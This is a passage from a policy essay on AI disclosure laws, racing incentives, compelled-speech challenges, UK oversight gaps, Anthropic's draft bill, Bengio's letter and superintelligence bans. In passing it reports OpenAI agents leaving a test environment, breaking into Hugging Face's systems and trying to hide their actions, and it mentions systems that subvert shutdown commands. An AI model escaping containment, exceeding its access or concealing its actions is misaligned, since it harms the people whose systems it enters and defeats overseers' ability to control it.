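The result changes if disclosure costs something, as Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia showed in the early 1980s. Call the cost c, and let t be the quality at which a company gains nothing either way. Silent companies range from 0 to t, so customers value them at t/2. A company of quality t that discloses ends up with t − c. Setting the two equal gives:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

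Companies whose quality is below 2c, where c is the cost of disclosure, stay silent. That is the bottom 20% when c = 10 and the bottom 60% when c = 30. When c is 50 or more, nobody discloses. Customers can't tell the silent companies apart, so when c = 30 they value all of them at 30, whether their true quality is 5 or 55.

Disclosure costs a frontier developer much more than the price of writing a report. The company has to run the tests, its rivals may learn something from the results, and injured people may use them in court. A legal duty makes silence more expensive than disclosure. It can also reduce the cost of disclosure, for instance by setting a standard test so that each company does not have to invent and defend its own.

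The free-disclosure result also depends on customers knowing that the company has something to disclose. Ronald Dye relaxed this assumption in 1985. Suppose that half the companies have never measured their quality, and that customers can't tell which. Silence is then weaker evidence of low quality, and in the example above a company that has measured its quality will keep quiet if that quality is below about 41, even when disclosure is free. AI looks similar, because outsiders often don't know whether a company has tested a model for a particular danger. A company may even benefit from not testing. If a rule required developers to test and to say which tests they ran, they could no longer hide a bad result by letting outsiders think they hadn't tested.

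Even if every company disclosed everything its customers cared about, the public could remain ignorant of the worst dangers, because "quality" in the model means quality to the buyer. Suppose two AI systems write software equally well, but one is more likely to help a stranger make a biological weapon. A software firm choosing between them would bear only a tiny share of that risk, so it would pay about the same for either. The developer of the more dangerous system therefore loses no sales by staying silent, and the developer of the safer one gains few by disclosing the difference. Some customers care about strangers or fear for their own reputations, but their concern would have to be strong enough to change prices. This is the best reason to doubt that competition will make a duty to disclose unnecessary, and it applies most strongly to the harms that worry people most.

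### What rivals need to see

Amodei and OpenAI both say that a company cannot safely hold back alone. Companies therefore have their own interest in disclosure, because an agreement to slow down is of little use to a company that can't tell whether the others are keeping it.

Whether disclosure would be enough depends on what each developer wants. Suppose two developers can each hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A developer that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, from racing, so it should hold back if p is above two-thirds. Two developers that would both prefer a slower pace could therefore race because they distrust each other, and credible information about each other could stop them.

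If the lone racer gets 5 instead of 3, the expected value of racing becomes 3p + 2. That is more than 4p for any value of p, so each developer races even if it is certain the other will not. Disclosure can't solve this problem by itself, although it could reveal cheating to someone with the power to punish it. Both companies' public statements suggest that they see themselves in the first situation, but a company in the second would have good reason to say the same.

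Some kinds of openness could make matters worse. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. In the model, the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to sacrifice safety. So developers should probably show rivals evidence of restraint and safety work, but reveal as little as possible about who is ahead.

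Kolt and colleagues propose something close to this. Only developers that report their risks, incidents and safeguards would receive the same information from other developers. Details of training runs would go only to the government. This arrangement would spread good practice and might shame careless companies. But if the aim is to pace development, rivals would want to check the size and timing of each other's training runs, which they couldn't see. A government body or an independent inspector could review those details and tell the other companies only whether each developer has kept within the agreed limits.

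### Dangerous details and trade secrets

The evidence that would best persuade an expert that a model is dangerous might also help someone use the model to do harm. Disclosure can also threaten commercial secrets. Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" and that the law would destroy trade secrets.

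Both complaints are partly fair. A company that spends heavily on finding better training data has less reason to do so if it must hand the results to competitors. But the complaints apply to publishing particular details, and few supporters of disclosure want everything published. Charnock and colleagues propose dividing information between public summaries and confidential detail, and Kolt and colleagues add tests for whoever receives the detail. Under these tests, government bodies should be able to keep the material secure, understand it, act on it and remain independent of the companies. Outside experts should know their field well and be good at spotting weaknesses.

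The two kinds of information are hard to separate. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a new alignment technique, which is both a safeguard that other developers ought to have and part of what makes a model commercially useful. Lawmakers can let companies withhold sensitive material, but companies may then also withhold material that is merely embarrassing. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, writes that such provisions can undercut transparency and don't remove every concern about trade secrets, but that they reduce the risk that a company will win compensation for lost property. The risk of abuse would be smaller if companies had to tell an official who could see the original what kind of material they had left out and why.

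### Compelled speech

In the United States, a company can also object that a disclosure law violates its freedom of speech. The First Amendment protects people from being made to speak as well as from being silenced, and it covers companies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that a court might apply:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive.
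- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must advance it directly without going further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, which takes its name from a Supreme Court case, is the most lenient. It allows the state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial speech, if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

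Courts used to apply the lenient test to most factual disclosures by businesses. They have become less predictable since 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law on notices in crisis pregnancy centres, partly because abortion was too controversial a subject for that test. Judges have since blocked cancer warnings about two chemicals, acrylamide and glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. This is a problem for AI disclosure laws, since experts disagree about nearly every severe risk that a legislature might want developers to discuss.

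xAI's challenge to AB 2013 is the first big test. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He treated the required summaries as commercial speech, because they help people compare models, and applied intermediate scrutiny. But he warned that xAI might still win. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and pressed its case there on 18 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

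Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for the company could reach beyond training data and endanger the safety disclosures that California, New York and Illinois require. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of nearly 30 signatories to a brief supporting California, thought such a ruling was unlikely but could be very damaging.

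A decision on climate laws suggests how the court may think. On 9 November, a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California statutes that made the state the first in the country to require climate disclosures (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). The panel allowed California to make large companies report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) attributes the result to the reports being factual and connected to the company's own business. The judges compared the reports to product warnings for investors and accepted studies in which mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

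The panel took the opposite view of requirements to disclose emissions by a company's suppliers and customers and to report on the financial risks of climate change. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk reports would have required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to reputation, and to judge how they should respond. The judges regarded this as compelled opinion on a contested political subject. They found both requirements likely to fail strict scrutiny, although the ruling is preliminary and the lower court must still decide the case.

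If judges reason the same way about AI, a law could safely require a developer to report how many serious incidents it had, the results of its tests or how long its models work without supervision. A requirement to assess the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe would be more vulnerable, which is unfortunate because such judgements are what people most need to hold a company to account for its decisions. The AI laws might still survive a challenge, because a developer assessing its own model is describing its own product, whereas the climate reports covered politics and the economy. Lawmakers could also require a company to publish its existing safety framework without dictating the contents. In a 2024 case about social media, the same appeals court suggested that a state could demand existing moderation policies but not reports on hate speech and misinformation.

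Confidential reporting may not avoid the problem. The Ninth Circuit has also blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess the risks their products pose to children, even though those assessments went to the state's attorney general on request, not to the public.

The panel in the climate ruling held that California could have pursued its aims in ways that restricted speech less, for example by regulating emissions directly. Many people favour disclosure laws for AI because such laws leave the important decisions to the companies. If courts forbid these laws, the odd consequence is that a legislature that wants to act may have to control the technology itself.

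The First Amendment limits what American governments, but not the European Union, can force companies to say. It does not settle whether developers have a moral duty to disclose, since a company may owe people an explanation that no court would order.

### Cost and box-ticking

Disclosure takes money and, more importantly, the time of people who could be making models safer. The expense matters less for frontier developers than for most companies, because there are few of them and they spend enormous sums on training. Bommasani and colleagues recommend thresholds so that rules meant for large companies don't apply to small ones. The greater danger is that staff learn to fill in the forms and stop thinking about the risks.

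Kierans and colleagues give the example of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. They cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that the system of governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious problems persisted despite formal compliance. Kierans and colleagues propose requiring companies to document how they dealt with emerging risks, including the trade-offs they made and their reasons. This would be harder to fake than a checklist, though a determined company could still invent plausible reasons.

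They also argue that good documentation benefits everyone, because a careful developer can use it to defend itself in court and obtain insurance. They point to aviation, where detailed software records and outside checks have not stopped innovation. This seems right for careful developers. A careless developer would be creating evidence against itself, so it will not be persuaded that transparency is in its interest. There would be little need for a duty if everyone did benefit.

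### Openness, trust and understanding

The philosopher Onora O'Neill raised a more basic doubt in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She observed that institutions had become much more open, yet the public did not seem to trust them more. She argued that openness removes secrecy, but that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and people can still deceive in public. Openness may even encourage deception, since people who know that strangers will read their words have a reason to write less candidly.

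Openness can have drawbacks. OpenAI was open about the Hugging Face break-in but not about the German wiki, so a reader impressed by its account of the break-in could have trusted the company too much. An engineer who expects every internal memo to become public may decide not to write down a worry.

O'Neill wanted people to be able to tell who deserves their trust, and to trust them. She did not conclude that institutions should keep more secrets. In later work she described trustworthiness as honesty, competence and reliability in the task at hand. A disclosure duty based on these criteria would give little weight to how much a company publishes. It would penalise misleading statements and allow someone to ask follow-up questions. It would also require companies to publish facts and final decisions, but leave staff some room for candid argument beforehand.

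In "Seeing without knowing" (2018), the communication scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise the idea that seeing inside a system is enough to understand and govern it. They list ten limits of transparency. Disclosure may achieve nothing if the people who receive it have no power. A company can bury an important fact among trivial ones. Some systems are too complex for inspection to explain, and others change so often that a description is soon out of date. They also object that transparency can put the burden on individuals to find, interpret and act on the information.

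Most of these points apply to large AI models. A person who obtained all of a model's billions of internal numbers would still not know why it gave a particular answer, or whether it would behave differently tomorrow. Ananny and Crawford suggest examining the whole system of people and machines instead of only the software. For a frontier developer, that would include who can override a safety team, what permissions a model has and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Ordinary people can understand much of this, so it is more suitable for public disclosure than the model's internals. The criticism applies to policies that require publication and nothing more. Bommasani and colleagues would largely agree, since they regard transparency as a means to accountability and think it often needs independent verification to work.

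### Who should be told what

The reasons for disclosure lead to different recipients and different information.

| Reason | Who needs to know | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| People are exposed to the risk | The public, including people who never use AI | Plain warnings of serious dangers and incidents, early enough to act on |
| Power should be answerable | Courts, legislatures and the public | Major safety decisions, the reasons for them and the evidence behind them |
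| Lawmakers need evidence | Legislators and specialist agencies | Test results, near misses, internal use and planned training runs |
| Markets leave facts out | Buyers, and regulators acting for third parties | Comparable test results for buyers, and evidence of harm to others for regulators |
| Rivals need assurance | Other developers, through an inspector | Whether each company is keeping to the agreed limits |

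A single document can't serve all of these people. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. Only 28% of the users thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, so the figures don't represent each group as a whole. The survey also asked about topics such as source citations, privacy policies and independent audits, so it doesn't show what people would want to know about a catastrophe. But one would expect this gap if technical people write the documents mainly for other technical people.

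The hardest choice is whether to direct information to the public or to specialists. Kolt and colleagues would send safety information to governments, other developers and independent experts. That serves lawmakers and rivals well, but gives little directly to the people who bear the risk. Bommasani and colleagues would often put the public first, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm and governments have limited resources. The two approaches are easier to combine if publication is the default and a company must justify each exception to an authority that sees the full version. That authority could then tell the public whether the published account is fair, without revealing what the company left out.

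## The case for binding public control, or for refusing to build

An official, embedded evaluator or journalist who learns that a model is dangerous may have no power to stop the company that built it. In September 2026 Jasper Jackson wrote in the newsletter Transformer that scrapping an OpenAI model called Astra 6.1 looked like a good decision, but that OpenAI shouldn't be the one to make it. People who favour binding public control would say that companies shouldn't make any such decisions, even the ones they get right.

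Others doubt that public control would be enough, or that it will come in time. They think no developer can be a good steward of such systems under present conditions. Some urge conscientious staff to leave, and some want the law to ban the most dangerous systems.

### The powers Britain lacks

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, sets out ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety that a government would need to fill. The committee, made up of British MPs from three parties, had opened its inquiry a month earlier by hearing former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. It then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

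Britain is a useful case because it already has a capable public body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models reached the public, and with attracting technical staff despite paying less than industry. But AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and a developer can release one that AISI considers too dangerous. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

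A statutory right of access would stop a company from withholding a model it expected to do badly. Without independent verification, which the committee lists separately, officials who receive a company's test results have to trust that its staff chose suitable tests and ran them properly. The MPs also found that the UK doesn't require companies to report incidents and gives whistleblowers too little protection.

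Advocates of binding public control want it to begin well before release, with rules on training, containment and how companies use their own models. A regulator with authority only over public releases could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal evaluation. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) likewise argues that safeguards in the United States should cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view.

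The power to stop a model depends on closing two of the other gaps. Parliament has not defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much, so an order to stop would rest on one official's opinion. Developers also don't have to produce evidence of safety before release. Requiring it would shift the burden of proof from objectors, who now have to show that a model is dangerous, to developers, who would have to show that it was safe enough. The committee holds that government, accountable to Parliament, should decide what risks society accepts. Under the companies' own safety frameworks, the developer sets the threshold and judges whether it has met it.

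An order to stop an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has to come before release because the developer can't recall the copies. The committee therefore asks for stronger safeguards before irreversible releases, and for better remedies for people harmed by AI. Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had argued that developers can too easily pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, which are often less able to prevent the harm.

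Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so Britain could keep a model off its own market but couldn't halt a training run in California. The committee accepts this and is collecting evidence on how the UK could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety. Some researchers support something similar. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports on an October open letter that also asked for AI breaches to be made public.

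The British government has moved slowly towards the committee's view. In September Kanishka Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Byrne he wanted people to see that day as the start of a new conversation about AI. Byrne (2026) says in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* that Burnham took up many of the principles in the committee's report. But AISI has to ask companies for access until Parliament legislates.

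### The bill Anthropic circulated

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, calls for governments to have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. But a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in the US Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, heavily qualified that authority.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model under the draft bill only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026) adds that a federal judge would hold the power to halt the model,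 so officials would have to make their case in court.

The figures of $1 billion and 50 people are not especially demanding. The word "imminent" is. Suppose a model has a probability p of causing damage H, and that delaying it costs C. On average, a delay is worthwhile if

pH > C, or p > C/H

If a delay would cost $5 billion and prevent $1 trillion in damage, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of that damage is above 0.5%. At 2%, the expected damage is $20 billion, four times the cost of the delay. But a judge could reasonably decide that damage with a 2% chance of happening isn't imminent. The dangers that worry people most also have low or unknown probabilities and would do enormous damage.

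Officials would get much of their evidence from independent evaluators, who would periodically assess the companies. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Evaluators would have to register with the department but would not need a licence. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. A company that disliked one evaluator's findings could still hire another next time. A licensing authority could punish evaluators who were too lenient. In its June framework, Anthropic had named evaluator licensing as one of the functions a federal regime might take over.

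The draft also departs from the June framework elsewhere. Quartz (2026) lists four kinds of catastrophic risk in the framework, but the draft's grounds for blocking a model omit one of them, AI-accelerated AI development. The framework also opposed overriding state laws unless Congress enacted rules at least as strong as its toughest proposals. The draft would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

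Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that Anthropic had put its framework into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices, and that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law. He added that some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become law. That is a fair explanation for pacing, but AI-accelerated development had been in the framework since June. Mowshowitz's main objection is that a company that wants strong rules shouldn't open with weak ones, because a draft like this becomes the starting point for negotiation.

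Other critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill whose sponsors include Representative Lori Trahan. According to CFO Dive, that bill would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model's development or deployment after making a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The department could therefore act faster and intervene before a model was finished. It would still have to find that the risk was imminent, so the arithmetic above is a problem for the FRONTIER Act as well. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) says Anthropic's draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He could be right, since a court might read a law that permits a halt on narrow grounds as excluding all others.

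Anthropic has since said that it will revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also tried to limit officials' discretion in a separate bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on, which Semafor's sources considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a report that disagreements with Anthropic put that bill on hold. The company had pushed for public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. Anthropic may sincerely believe that courts are safer than agencies. Even so, a company that asks for regulation and then negotiates over who can stop it is a poor substitute for an independent legislature.

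### Bengio's argument for leaving

Yoshua Bengio did some of the research behind deep learning, the technique modern AI depends on. His *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026) is an open letter to the researchers he trained and to those who learned from his work.

He had supplied the main premise the previous month, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, when he said that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks yet offer no convincing technical solution. In the letter he addresses the people trying to find one. He concedes that they have real reasons to stay at the companies, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model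 easier to ship. This is the most uncomfortable part of the argument for a safety researcher, because fixing a model's worst faults may prevent an accident but may also remove the last objection to releasing it.

Bengio then addresses the usual defences of the race. American companies say that China must not be first to fully automate AI research, and each believes that it alone would use the result morally. He rejects both claims because he thinks neither country and none of the companies is ready to build AI safely. If he is right, it matters much less who gets there first, since a country gains nothing by beating its rival to a system it can't control. He also doesn't expect adequate regulation in time, even though the companies ask for it.

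Bengio offers his own alternative. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that aims to build AI that won't scheme against people and will respect their safety instructions. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to the work, but he writes that it lacks time and people.

Bengio also says that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, which he calls motivated reasoning. His account gives researchers a good reason to distrust their own arguments for staying. But it should also make readers a little wary of his argument, because he is now recruiting for LawZero, which he founded. LawZero would also have to catch up with companies that have far more money, and a safe design that arrives after a dangerous one may be of little use.

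His conclusion is less absolute than the title suggests. It rests on present conditions, in which companies are racing, nobody has shown how to control the systems they hope to build, and governments haven't set the limits he still wants them to set. CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition* quotes him as saying that even well-meaning leaders have to race to survive, so people need to agree on rules that apply to every company.

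### A ban on superintelligence

A law can bind every company in a country, whereas one person's resignation doesn't bind their company and one company's withdrawal doesn't bind its rivals. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying a superintelligent system. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders referred to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents also tried to hide what they were doing.

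Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, give two definitions of superintelligence, and a system that meets either would be illegal:

- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

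Common Dreams reports that the bill would also prohibit systems that can subvert commands to shut down. Other advanced development would pause until a new federal regulator, a cabinet-level agency according to MeriTalk, had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause would therefore be temporary but cover much more than the permanent ban, which applies to one class of system.

The first definition could cover products that millions of people use, because current models already match people at a good deal of intellectual work. If lawmakers narrowed it, they would need some measure of where human performance ends, and developers would argue about every benchmark. The second definition is closer to what people fear, but nobody can safely test directly whether a system could overthrow a government. Regulators would have to infer this from lesser abilities, such as breaking into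 computers or escaping containment, and set the limit well below the level they consider dangerous.

A similar British bill from the MP Alex Sobel would ban superintelligent AI and restrict its precursors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It would create criminal offences with large fines or imprisonment, and oblige the government to seek a global ban. The American bill would also direct the United States to pursue international agreements, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says.

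Much depends on these clauses, because a national ban would leave foreign developers free to continue. Bengio's letter describes the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed within a year. Bengio presents this as a warning about races that neither side will leave first, but a sceptic could equally cite it as evidence that rivals won't agree to stop.

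### Whether safety-minded people should stay

The most common reply to Bengio is that if everyone who worries about safety follows his advice and leaves, the most dangerous models will be left to the people who worry least. This is a serious objection to people leaving one at a time, because a manager can quickly replace one cautious engineer, perhaps with a less cautious one. It is weaker if many leave together, since a company that loses a large share of its experts has to slow down.

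Employees who resign take their expertise with them, which the objection also overlooks. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, and that he is joining METR, one of the groups whose evaluators work on site at OpenAI. A government that wanted the powers on the British committee's list would also have to hire people who could find faults that a model's makers had missed, and many people with that experience work for the companies. Outside evaluators are in a weaker position than employees in one respect, because a company can currently end their access.

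People who stay can also speak out. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, senior colleagues who kept their jobs publicly endorsed his view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). So people have more options than Bengio's title implies. The case for staying is strongest for people who can name a decision they changed or expect to change, and weak for those who mainly make the company look responsible.

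### Less careful rivals

Amodei's argument for building assumes that a careful company helps a careless one by withdrawing. Suppose, for illustration, that two companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and that the careful one would have a 10% chance of losing control of it and the careless one a 20% chance. The overall risk is then 15%. If the careful company withdraws, the risk rises to 20%, unless the careless company uses the lack of competition to take more time. Withdrawal reduces the risk only if that extra time brings the careless company's risk below 15%.

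Now suppose that care makes little difference because nobody knows how to control such a system, so the figures are 19% and 20%. The overall risk starts at 19.5%, and withdrawal would be justified even if the remaining company slowed only slightly. Amodei's position depends on something like the first case, and Bengio's on something like the second.

A binding rule avoids the problem among the companies it covers, because none of them gains by breaking ranks unless it can cheat. Foreign companies are harder to bind. The British committee observes that Chinese developers are producing more open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control after release. American or British rules wouldn't govern how those models are trained. But this is a better argument for seeking an agreement with China than for leaving American companies unregulated, since it was American companies'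 agents that escaped.

### Governments that abuse their power or get it wrong

A government with the power to stop AI models can also use it to punish the companies that build them. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Techyes reports that Anthropic sued, accusing the government of violating its constitutional rights. Another White House decision against Anthropic in June led Senator Brian Schatz to accuse the administration of "picking winners and losers", according to *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026).

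This is the best defence of the court in Anthropic's draft bill. A company with that history has good reason to fear an official who can shut down its product by signing a finding. But a judge can check for abuse without such a demanding standard of proof. Congress could let the Commerce Department halt a model at once and require a judge to confirm the order within days. It could also require proof of a serious risk instead of an imminent one.

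Honest officials will also make mistakes. They may stop a harmless model that would have helped find a new drug, or approve a dangerous one and give everybody false confidence in it. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* discusses recent proposals in California and Congress, and argues that an emergency power is worth little unless people know which evidence triggers it, who may act and whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure. All three can be settled in advance. Testing the procedure matters because a government would have to work through the company's staff, and OpenAI's staff were slow to stop the misbehaving training job in September.

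### What each side has to be right about

The case for public control holds only if officials can recognise a dangerous model, and act on what they see, sooner or more reliably than its developer would. AISI's record suggests that a government can acquire the expertise, but it is little evidence of whether officials would act in time, because AISI has never had the power to stop anything. Courts and legislatures must also be able to restrain a government that wants to misuse its control, and enough countries must cooperate for national rules to matter.

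The case for refusing to build holds only if careful developers are not much safer than careless ones, or if refusal would slow the whole field. A ban requires a definition of superintelligence that a regulator can apply before anyone has built it. Both approaches also depend on researchers using the extra time to get closer to controlling such systems. Otherwise, a pause would postpone the danger, which has some value, but would not remove it.

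Defenders of self-government assume that executives will hold back a profitable model on evidence well short of proof, and supporters of disclosure assume that publication will make somebody act. If either group is right, the powers on the British committee's list are less urgent, but they are needed if companies can publish bad news and carry on as before.

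## What disclosure laws require and what they leave out

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union each require frontier developers to disclose some information. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. State officials said that OpenAI did not have to report the incident, but the company notified EU authorities. This difference is mainly due to how each law defines an incident.

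### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that it adopts key elements of the report by Bommasani and colleagues. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

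A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

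California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but it does not set or approve the framework's thresholds. These penalties are a real improvement on voluntary promises, but they also give the company's lawyers a reason to promise as little as possible.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report covers only the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can include all of this in a system card.

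SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only employees use does not require a public report. Instead, a large developer sends the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements.

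Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual report on these incidents that does not identify the companies.

A company may black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. But no official routinely sees the original, so the law does little to prevent the abuse of redactions described earlier.

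SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company whose model passes the computing threshold must also report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 if it fails to.

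### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state legislature passed a distinctive bill in 2025 and then, at the governor's insistence, replaced most of it with language from California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same thresholds, framework, transparency report and definition of an incident as SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version does not require third-party audits or protect whistleblowers, and that its fines are lower than those in the original proposal.

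New York gives developers less time than California to report an incident. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and paid a share of the office's costs. This requirement is closer to a register than a licence, since the statement gives the company's addresses, main owners and contacts, and contains nothing about safety. A company that doesn't file one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. A more important difference from California's law is that the New York office can write rules requiring further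 reports, for example on what a company learned after an incident. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable power, so New York may be able to close some gaps without new legislation.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* adds that the auditors will check each year whether a company has met its own safety commitments. A company with weak commitments could therefore pass easily.

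Illinois requires developers to report incidents to its emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the maximum fines match New York's. Only the attorney general can seek them, and Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* mentions an amendment confirming that private citizens cannot sue under the law. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as similar enough to form a national standard in practice, since developers operate in all three states.

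### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

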